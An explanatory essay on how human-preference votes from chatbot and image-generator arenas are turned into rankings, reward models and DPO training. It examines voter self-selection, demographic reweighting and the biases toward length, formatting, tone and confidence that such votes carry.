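Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena's data moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Both votes were upsets, one a loss to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Upsets have such a large effect because each vote shifts the fitted scores in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. If a model was given a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score 19 times as far as a win would.

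Deleting two of the 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, but the researchers had searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Deleting two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The two models were also closely related and had nearly equal scores, so the change in ranking was small. Rankings of NBA teams are similarly sensitive, and deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough to swap the top two.

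Margins of error do less than one would hope to keep readers from taking such a lead seriously. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on rankings that allowed for uncertainty and still found arenas where a model lost sole first place after a small deletion of votes.

The MT-bench ranking was much harder to change than the others, which Huang and colleagues suggest is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But MT-bench also has only six models, probably with larger gaps between them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference. Changing the Chatbot Arena ranking then took nine deletions instead of two, but the MT-bench ranking became easier to change.

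### From ranking models to scoring outputs

A reward model uses the same formula, with individual outputs in place of competitors. If r is the score it gives an output, then for each vote training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen output wins. If the reward model scores the chosen output 2 and the rejected one 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model slightly after each batch of votes to reduce the average loss.

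A leaderboard has thousands of votes on each model, but most individual outputs appear in only a few votes, and the outputs a developer later wants to score appear in none. A reward model therefore has to predict the score from the text or pixels, and it learns whatever winning outputs tend to share.

A reward model can need little training. *Pick-a-Pic* used its votes to train one called PickScore, starting from CLIP, a network that had already learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns the prompt into one list of numbers and the picture into another, and the score depends on how well the two lists match. The training set contained 583,747 comparisons, with the target set at 50–50 for ties. Training used 4,000 batches of 128 comparisons, which is less than one full pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight graphics processors.

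*Pick-a-Pic* then tested PickScore on 500 prompts, each from a different user. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 60.8% for CLIP before the extra training. A popular predictor of how attractive a picture looks did no better than guessing. *Pick-a-Pic* describes PickScore's result as superhuman because it beat the human judges' 68.0%. That description is generous, since chance could easily produce a difference of 2.5 percentage points with 500 test cases. PickScore's much larger lead over the original CLIP is better evidence that it learned something from the votes.

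A reward model can't be expected to predict votes with nearly 100% accuracy, because people disagree. If people split 60–40 over a pair of pictures, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, measured how often hired raters agreed with one another. The raters agreed 65% of the time on pictures from two neighboring versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93% of the time on pictures from the newer version and a much weaker generator. A reward model that is 70% accurate on close pairs may be near the limit.

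PickScore's builders used it to pick the best of many candidate images, which they made by varying the random starting point and adding phrases like "award-winning" to the prompt. People preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. However, PickScore sometimes chose the prettier picture over the one that followed the prompt.

### Training the generator on the votes

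Picking the best candidate leaves the generator as it was. To change the generator, a developer can train it against the reward model, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023 and which needs no separate reward model. DPO starts with two copies of the generator and freezes one of them. It then defines an output's reward by how much more likely the other copy has become to produce it:

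reward = β × log( probability in the tuned copy / probability in the frozen copy )

This reward goes into the same loss as before. For each vote, training makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, using the frozen copy as the baseline. The number β controls how far the tuned copy can move from the frozen one, with larger values keeping it closer.

This method needs the probability of each output, which made it hard to apply to image generators. Most of them were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, and there is no practical way to calculate how probable a finished picture was. Diffusion-DPO, by Bram Wallace and colleagues, uses a substitute for the probability. It adds noise to both pictures in a pair and measures how accurately two copies of the generator, one being tuned and one frozen, predict the added noise. Training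 then pushes the tuned copy to improve on the frozen one more for the picture that won the vote than for the one that lost.

Wallace and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic's votes to train an image generator with Diffusion-DPO, an early demonstration that choices made on a public website could change a generator itself. *Emotion-Director* (2025), a paper on image generation, credits Diffusion-DPO with noticeably improving both picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt. The existing pairs were enough for training, so visitors didn't have to vote on the tuned generator's own pictures, and other researchers could reuse the same pairs.

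Researchers were still using Pick-a-Pic and PickScore in 2026. *Linear-DPO* (2026) trains on the second release of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs, and describes it as the standard dataset for preference training. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) uses 150,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. In October 2026, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reported results in PickScore and compared its method with Diffusion-DPO, which it said took about twice as long to train.

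Among the reward models that researchers still use in 2026, PickScore is the clearest case of one trained on public votes. HPS v2 and ImageReward often appear beside it, but both learned from paid raters, with HPS v2 using 645,090 choices by hired contractors. The first version of HPS did use about 25,000 picks by Discord users. The two versions are easy to confuse, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes the Discord picks to HPS v2. All of these models come from published research on images, while companies mostly keep private what they use to tune their commercial generators.

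The popularity of one dataset makes progress hard to judge. If researchers tune a generator on Pick-a-Pic's votes and then measure it with PickScore, they are using the same voters twice. A higher score shows that the tuning achieved its aim, but new people might not like the pictures any better. *Linear-DPO* reports five other automatic scores alongside PickScore, which helps a little. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization* also asked people to judge its pictures separately on realism, beauty, faithfulness to the prompt and overall preference, which is a better check.

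Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic came from prompts that appeared more than 50 times, although these made up only 4.7% of all prompts. Unless researchers correct for this, as PickScore's builders did, a small number of persistent users have a large influence. The votes are also getting old. A generator tuned on this data in 2026 learns from choices that a few thousand people made in 2023 between pictures from that period's generators.

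## Who votes, and what a self-selected sample can show

A ranking fitted to votes describes the preferences of the people who voted. Whether it also describes the preferences of most AI users, or of the public, depends on who those voters are. They are self-selected, meaning that they heard about a site, visited it and chose to vote, and they may prefer different answers from people who don't vote.

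### What arenas know about their voters

In 2024 Chatbot Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, wrote that they expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest language models, and that this could bias the results. The site was getting one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes when it added a model or updated the leaderboard, as one would expect if many voters followed AI news. No demographic survey of its voters appears to be public.

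The public voting log gives each voter an identifier derived from a network address. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 identifiers behind about 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four votes each. In the votes they analyzed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the total. The number of identifiers only approximates the number of voters, because a whole office may share one address and someone who votes at home and on a phone can have two.

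The log also includes the language of each prompt. Up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Chen and colleagues analyzed votes nearly all from 2024, and 57% of those were in English, so the mix of voters seems to have changed quickly.

The best figures on users' countries come from *Search Arena* (2025), a paper about an arena for chatbots that search the web. IP addresses placed the arena's 11,650 users in 136 countries, led by the United States (18.7%), Russia (9.9%), Germany (5.9%) and China (5.5%). Russia has less than 2% of the world's people, and India, which has the most, is not in the top four. Some of the locations must be wrong, since a person using a VPN appears to be wherever the VPN's server is. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a company press release from January 2026, reports more than 5 million monthly users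 in 150 countries, but many of them may never vote.

Chiang and colleagues used software to sort the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with only about 1% of the prompts. The topics range from poetry and travel plans to SQL databases and multi-threaded C++. This is good evidence that the site tests models on varied requests, but weaker evidence that the voters are varied, because AI researchers also ask about everyday topics such as travel.

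The log has no information on voters' age, sex, education or occupation. The company may know more than it publishes. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* lists age, country and postal code among its types of data, but according to the site's help page, LMArena shares "just the conversation and votes". Visitors cast 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026, and over the same period LMArena released data on about 145,000 battles, equal to 0.3% of the number of votes. An arena can ask voters about themselves, as the Basque arena did.

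### Five million voters and a sample of 200

The LMArena help page said, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." In June 2026, Angelopoulos compared the site to a democracy in *$100M in eight months* and called voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". More votes make a leaderboard more reliable in one sense, because they shrink the margins of error, but they don't make it more representative if they come from the same kind of people as before.

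Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much accuracy a large sample loses when people select themselves into it. Suppose a fraction f of a population answers a question. The difference between their average answer and the average for the whole population is then

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers differ. Across the whole population, ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer would be. If people who prefer model A are a little more likely to vote than people who prefer B, ρ is positive and the votes overstate A's support. The equation is exact however the sample was collected, as long as people report their real preferences.

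A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of the error above gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

m = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Suppose 5 million voters stand in for a billion people who use AI, so that f is 0.005, and suppose the correlation between voting and preferring A is also 0.005. Then m is 0.005025 × 40,000, or about 200. The correlation here is an assumption. Nobody has measured it for an arena, and the result depends heavily on it:

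| Assumed correlation | A's share of votes if all users split 50–50 | Error in arena score | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.7% | 5 points | about 5,000 |
| 0.005 | 53.5% | 25 points | about 200 |
| 0.02 | 64.1% | 101 points | about 13 |

Because so few people vote, even a correlation of 0.005 matters. It means that 535 of every 100,000 people who prefer A vote, compared with 465 of every 100,000 who prefer B. The resulting error of 25 rating points is about the same as the gap between first and seventh place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The usual formula for 5 million independent answers would give a margin of error of only about 0.04 percentage points. If the number of voters doubled and the correlation stayed the same, their votes would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

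The figure of 0.005 comes from survey data on the 2016 US presidential election. Meng used the data to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between people saying how they would vote and supporting Donald Trump, whose supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of that size, an estimate from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, is as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

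The example has 5 million people, whereas Arena's 82 million votes come from a smaller, unpublished number of people. Those who vote most often have the most influence on the results, which makes the correlation worse if their tastes are unusual.

Enthusiasts could skew a ranking if they prefer different models than other people do, or ask for different things. A general fondness for AI among voters would not affect the ranking, because it would favor all models equally.

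*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) measured the error in two large COVID-19 surveys by comparing them with government counts of people who had received a first vaccine dose. In spring 2021, one survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and the other, run by the US Census Bureau, collected about 75,000 per round. By May, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14, while an Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey's weekly estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

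A leaderboard only needs to rank models correctly, and a ranking can be right even when every score is too high. Bradley and colleagues also ranked the US states by vaccine uptake. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official one. By May the correlation was 0.78, even though the survey's overall estimate had become worse. One possible reason is that the real differences between states had grown large enough to outweigh the bias. If so, an arena should be better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ordering the top ten.

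The Facebook survey's designers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose. They had built theirs to track trends and compare places. For tasks such as deciding which areas need resources, they estimated its effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This is a fair objection to judging the whole survey by the "fewer than ten" figure, but the growing error in the national estimate would also have misled anyone tracking the national trend.

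### Reweighting the voters

Pollsters often try to correct an unrepresentative sample with post-stratification, reweighting answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose 80% of an arena's voters are under 35, and model A is preferred by 60% of these younger voters and 30% of the older ones. A then wins 54% of the votes. If 30% of the population is under 35, the reweighted figure is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%, and A loses.

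The standard example is a series of polls on Xbox, Microsoft's games console, before the 2012 US presidential election. Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman published the results in 2015, using answers from about 350,000 players. Men made up 93% of the players but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the players but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election. The researchers divided people by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 possible combinations. Most combinations had few players or none, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each one from data on similar groups. They then weighted each combination by its share of the electorate, based on exit polls from 2008. The adjusted figures followed the professional polling averages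 and came close to the election result.

This works if the people who answer resemble the people in the same group who don't. The Xbox polls had a good chance of meeting that condition because players reported their previous vote. Once a pollster knows that someone is a 25-year-old man with a degree who voted for Barack Obama in 2008, knowing that he owns an Xbox adds little to a prediction of his next vote.

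Weighting worked less well for the vaccine surveys. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not education, so it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Adding education would have helped but might not have been enough. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high, presumably because respondents differed from nonrespondents in ways that the weights did not cover.

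To adjust for self-selection as the Xbox polls did, an arena's operators would need to know which facts about voters predict their taste in AI answers, ask voters for those facts, and find the population's figures for them. Age may be one such fact, but nobody has found any as informative as a person's previous vote is in election polling. The operators would also have no equivalent of an election result to check their estimates against.

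Language is an exception, since the log already includes it. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided LMArena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. When they pooled all the votes, the voting rule they were studying picked a single winner, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which no other model in the set beat head to head. But it did noticeably worse in some languages. They then considered choosing among several models at random, and looked for the mix with the highest win rate in the group where it did worst. The best mix contained Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. A leaderboard that pools all languages therefore depends partly on how many people from each language community visit.

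### HUMAINE, a ranking weighted to the census

HUMAINE is the largest attempt to compare chatbots using a demographically balanced sample. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They balanced recruitment across 22 demographic groups, each defined by country and one of age, ethnicity or political affiliation. A Hispanic Democrat under 35, for example, could count toward three groups.

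Participants chose their own topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side, sending each message to both. They had to send at least three messages before they could vote, and the median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 on Chatbot Arena. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five questions: how well the models did the task, how they communicated, how smoothly the conversation went, how far they could be trusted to behave safely and ethically, and which was better overall. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task took about 15 minutes. An AI model detected and warned people who made no effort, and the researchers removed anyone who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

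The researchers then fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. Each chatbot has a basic strength, plus an adjustment for each group. To predict how a 60-year-old Labour supporter will compare two chatbots, the model adds the adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics to each chatbot's basic strength. Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments using census weights to produce the final ranking. Because the adjustments are only added together, the model can't represent a taste found only among, say, young Conservatives.

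Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons of that age. Among people 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Older people also declared more overall ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

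A shift of 2.8 places is hard to interpret because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a small difference in taste can move one of them several places. The results for Magistral Medium are more persuasive because it was near the top. They suggest that an arena with mostly young voters could rank a model first that older people would rank much lower.

Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. In at least 55% of comparisons, people picked an overall winner but judged the two models equal on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary conversations gave people little to judge by. The second explanation fits the subjects people chose, since a conversation about football, for example, rarely tests a model's ethics.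 More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and health, sports, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. In arenas that ask only for an overall winner, most votes probably provide little information about trust, although datasets do show differences in how people judge refusals and flattery.

All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants and sells access to them. A finding that self-selected crowds are inadequate is good for its business. The researchers have released their data, so others can check the analysis, but this commercial interest is relevant to the paper's recommendations about what the industry should buy, which go beyond its measurements.

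Paid panels are self-selected too. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), which drew on 1,000 Prolific participants, warns that such a panel consists of people comfortable enough online to take surveys for money, and that its sample was much more comfortable with technology than the country as a whole. Weighting by age can't correct that if a 70-year-old who takes online surveys differs from one who doesn't. HUMAINE's weights also leave out education, one of the gaps in the Facebook survey. But unlike an arena, HUMAINE collected enough information for others to see what is missing.

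### Whose choices should a ranking predict?

Even a sample that matched the census perfectly might be the wrong aim. A Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, found that 61% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. People aged 65 and over make up more than a fifth of American adults, but at those rates they make up only about a tenth of the adults who have used ChatGPT. A company choosing a model for its current customers would want to weight votes to match those customers, and perhaps by how much they use its product. A government choosing a chatbot for a public service would have more reason to match the census.

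For some purposes, arena voters may be the right people to ask. Meng himself stresses that the quality of a dataset depends on what it is for. For predicting which model programmers and hobbyists will switch to next month, people who try every new release are a much better sample than a representative group of adults. Other people may later follow the advice of these early users.

There is also some evidence that the voters are not so unusual. Gemini 2.5 Pro won both among LMArena's self-selected voters and in HUMAINE's census-weighted panel, although two methods can easily agree on a winner when one model has a clear lead. The stronger model's steady share of decided votes in 2024 points the same way, since many of those votes came from newcomers. (That share is an average over many pairs, so Chen and colleagues note that it could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.)

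Chiang and colleagues compared a sample of votes with the judgments of experts who had looked up the facts. Users agreed with experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons, not far below the 79% to 90% on which two experts agreed with each other. This supports the quality of the votes but is a weak test of whether the voters are typical. The experts were graduate students at UC Berkeley, where several of the site's founders worked, and they probably had more in common with the hobbyists and researchers who used the site than with the public.

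Even if enthusiasts are the target, arena voters are not a random sample of them. Most conversations end without a vote, and the most active voters contribute many votes each. The defense that enthusiasts are the target also does not support the company's broader claim to represent people.

An arena could test that claim with a fairly small survey. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026), a research group, and Ipsos used Ipsos's KnowledgePanel to poll 2,021 American adults about their use of AI. Ipsos recruits the panel by mailing a sample of home addresses, so people can't sign up on their own, and it lends a tablet and an internet connection to those who lack them. The Axios poll that came closest on vaccinations used the same panel. People can still decline the invitation, but if the result is close to a random sample, 2,021 people would tell a developer more about one pair of models than the 5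 million voters in the example, whose votes were about as informative as a random sample of 200.

A panel of that size can't replace an arena, which gathers new prompts for hundreds of models every day. But it could show how much the arena's voters differ from other people on a few dozen important pairs, and the arena could then correct for the difference. AI developers have already recruited panels of the public to help set rules for their models, so asking a panel to compare answers would not be a large step.

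## What a quick side-by-side choice rewards

Even voters who matched the census perfectly could reward the wrong things if they voted as fast as many arena visitors probably do. Someone comparing two answers about a leaking tap can see within seconds which is longer, which has headings and numbered steps, and which sounds friendlier. To find out which is right, they would have to look up the valve or take the tap apart. With images, voters notice strong color at once, but checking a picture against a prompt with a dozen requirements takes patience. Code that looks tidy can fail when someone runs it.

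### How far votes follow the truth

Voters give some weight to accuracy. In the sample that Chiang and colleagues checked, users agreed with experts who had looked up the facts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) examined 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena. They had AI judges score the answers on 12 qualities, then trained a program to predict the votes from those scores. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the best predictors.

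Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right regardless of truth. When GPT-4o scored the answers, plausibility predicted votes better than correctness did. The two are hard to separate because a correct answer usually sounds right too. They differ when a confident answer is wrong, and a voter who doesn't check will then choose badly. The answers came from early models such as GPT-3.5, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of current models.

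Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* tested this more directly by deliberately adding flaws to answers. Its judges, who included crowd workers and experts, rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives an idea of how much length matters. SEAL Showdown is an arena inside the company's chat app, which occasionally asks users mid-conversation to compare two replies. A reply 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The extra text would take about six minutes to read, so many voters probably chose the longer reply without reading all of it.

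Votes also can't reward correctness when both answers are correct, and many requests are easy. On SEAL Showdown, coding made up 12.4% of requests and reasoning problems 4.0%, and most requests needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education. Letting Claude models think for longer helped on the harder requests but made little difference on the rest. GPT-5 Chat came first in September 2025. Scale AI was surprised by how much lower users rated GPT-5, a related model that OpenAI had optimized for coding and agent tasks.

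### Taking style out of the score

By the summer of 2024, people were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena, and why Claude ranked lower than their own experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control to find out. It adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

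P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g × d))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, and g is a number that the software estimates from the votes along with the strengths. If g is zero, length makes no difference. The full version has four such terms, for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

LMSYS measured each difference in proportion to the total for the two answers. For length this is

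(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the four effects comparable.

The software can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because neither model in a pair always writes the longer answer. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, the software attributes the difference to length. The adjusted score estimates how well A would do against answers of the same length and layout.

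Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after this kind of rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 43 arena points, enough to turn an even match into a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from their tendency to appear in longer answers.

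The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The complaints about GPT-4o mini and Claude therefore had some basis. The leader stayed first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie with it on hard prompts. Models lower in the ranking moved many places, partly because their scores were so close.

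### What the adjustment misses and what it removes by mistake

Style control can correct only for features someone has thought to measure. In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone, using an AI model to sort the tone of chatbots' answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

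The percentages for tone don't account for which model wrote each answer. If better models also tended to be more cheerful in early 2025, some of the apparent advantage of a cheerful tone comes from the quality of those models. The adjusted ranking handles this better because it estimates model strength and the effect of tone together.

Even the position of an answer can affect votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026, and the resulting votes favored the answer on the left. If the site assigns the sides at random, position is unrelated to quality, so Arena could safely add a term to remove the effect.

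Length and formatting are harder to correct for because they can be part of what makes an answer good. Someone fixing a leak under a sink will find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph, and an answer may be longer because it covers a second possible cause. LMSYS gives the example of a model explaining its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and better. The fit doesn't separate useful length from padding, so it removes credit for both.

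Scale AI found that slower replies won more often when users watched both replies appear as the models wrote them. It suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason for longer, and if that improves their answers, controlling for loading time removes part of that improvement from the ranking. When Scale AI controlled only for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh.

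Correcting for formatting looks more justified in the case of OpenAI's o3. It often returned plain text on SEAL Showdown because Scale AI used the models' raw output and didn't ask them to format it. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Its low rank partly reflected the site's setup, though visitors were still right to find the plain replies harder to read. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

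The same style can also affect votes more in one setting than in another. In August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on its search leaderboard because style was affecting search votes differently from chat votes. Using a single coefficient for all chat prompts has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it treats extra length as equally attractive in a travel plan and in an answer to a yes-or-no question.

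A better test would randomize the style. The site could store one answer in two versions, with and without headings, and show each to different visitors against the same competing answer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Such trials would show how much headings change votes, but not whether the headings helped readers. Researchers would have to measure that with something besides votes, such as how many people who asked how to fix a tap then fixed it.

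Arena publishes both adjusted and unadjusted rankings for four of its leaderboards (text, vision, search and documents). The unadjusted ranking is more useful to a company that wants to put a model in front of customers as it is, since they will see the formatting. A developer who can set the length and layout separately will get more use from the adjusted one. Adjusting the ranking doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on them will still learn that long answers win unless the developer corrects for length in training too.

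### The traits that win votes

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of traits in the votes. They took 10,000 English conversations that Chatbot Arena had collected between June and August 2024 and used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as confidence or politeness. They then compared these labels with the votes.

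Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1 and multiplies two things:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI model found that one answer had more of the trait. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the voter chose that answer. If one answer was better formatted in 60% of pairs, and voters chose it in 64% of those, the strength would be (0.64 − 0.36) × 0.6, or about 0.17.

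Structured formatting scored highest, followed by verbosity at 0.16, factual correctness at 0.11, and giving examples and sounding confident at 0.10 each. Conciseness scored −0.09, an evasive tone −0.07, and admitting limits or uncertainty −0.05. Rewarding confidence and penalizing admitted uncertainty is worrying if voters don't check which answer was right. But models may also admit uncertainty more often when they have no good answer, which gives voters a good reason to prefer the other one.

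A trait can score low because the two answers rarely differ on it, so a low score for correctness doesn't show that voters care more about formatting than about truth. Suppose only 20% of pairs differed in correctness, and the more correct answer won 77% of those. The strength of correctness would be 0.54 × 0.2, or 0.11, even though it decided votes far more reliably than formatting did in the earlier example. The AI model may also have missed some of the same errors as the voters, which would make the votes look more accurate than they were.

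The same method shows that a preference for length also appears outside arenas. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and an AI model (GPT-4 Turbo) judged the same 10,000 pairs.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
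| More concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

MultiPref's judges favored long answers about twice as strongly as arena voters did. The two datasets have different prompts and models, so this doesn't prove that arena voters are less swayed by length, but it makes it hard to attribute the preference for length to careless anonymous voters. The comparison within MultiPref is cleaner because everyone judged the same pairs. Experts gave less weight to length and formatting than non-experts did, and non-experts gave them slightly less weight than the AI model did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely more on rules of thumb. The gap between experts and non-experts is small, though, and the experts still clearly preferred longer answers.

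The tone people prefer seems to depend on the subject, so a joke that helps a birthday poem win a vote may hurt an answer about abortion. PRISM, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations, concentrates on controversial topics and questions of values. Its participants, like arena voters, favored verbose, confident and correct answers, but they preferred more polite and less casual language.

### Texture and lighting in 3D Arena

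Pictures and 3D objects can have qualities that take time to see, even though they have no facts to check. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a site where visitors compare objects that AI models made from a picture. By 30 May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes on 19 models. The models all worked from the same 100 pictures, and visitors could rotate and enlarge both objects before voting.

Some models produce only a shape, while others also add a texture, the colored image that covers an object's surface. Models with textures averaged 1,241 points and those without averaged 1,097. With that gap, the textured object would be expected to win about 70% of the time. The averages come from different models, so other differences in quality may account for some of the gap. Hi3DGen, which makes objects without textures, outranked several models that add them.

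The file format mattered too. Most models on the site make meshes, which are surfaces built from flat polygons. Three make Gaussian splats, which represent an object as a cloud of soft colored blobs. When models are weighted by votes, splats averaged 16.6 points more than meshes. Two of the splat models ranked first and second, but the third, LGM, ranked sixteenth and had about 60% of the votes for the three, which pulled their average down. If each model counted equally, the splats' lead would be about 83 points.

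TRELLIS offers a better comparison because the same model can produce both formats. Its splats scored 78 points more than its meshes, so they would be expected to win 61% of votes between the two. The site showed the splats in bright colors without simulated lighting but lit the meshes like objects in a scene, which can leave parts of them dull or dark. The 78-point gap therefore reflects differences in both format and lighting.

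Animators and game developers usually need meshes with good topology, an arrangement of polygons that bends cleanly when a character moves. One entry on the site rebuilt objects from a model called InstantMesh with better topology, using fewer than 1,000 polygons. It scored 1,016, while InstantMesh itself scored 1,278. With those scores, visitors would be expected to prefer the original about 82% of the time, though rebuilding also removed visible detail. Visitors could have checked the topology in the site's wireframe view, which showed the polygons.

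Ebert's explanation is that the eye takes in color and brightness faster than the details of a shape, so a rapid choice favors the brighter object. That may be right, but most visitors probably had no plans to animate anything, and the brighter object may be better for someone who only wants to look at it. Ebert recommends tests that ask people to choose an object for a stated task, which would help separate the two explanations.

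### Why a new model can score too high

New models often enter a leaderboard near the top, and often they are better than earlier models. But voters may also prefer their outputs because they have seen few like them, which is novelty bias, or the launch may have attracted people with different tastes and requests. The voting record shows the extra wins but not which of these caused them.

Hiding the models' names limits novelty bias, because voters can't deliberately favor a new model if they can't tell which one it is. Novelty can then affect their votes only through the output itself. A picture in an unfamiliar style may attract more attention, and a chatbot that opens its answers in a new way may seem fresher than one whose habits voters already know.

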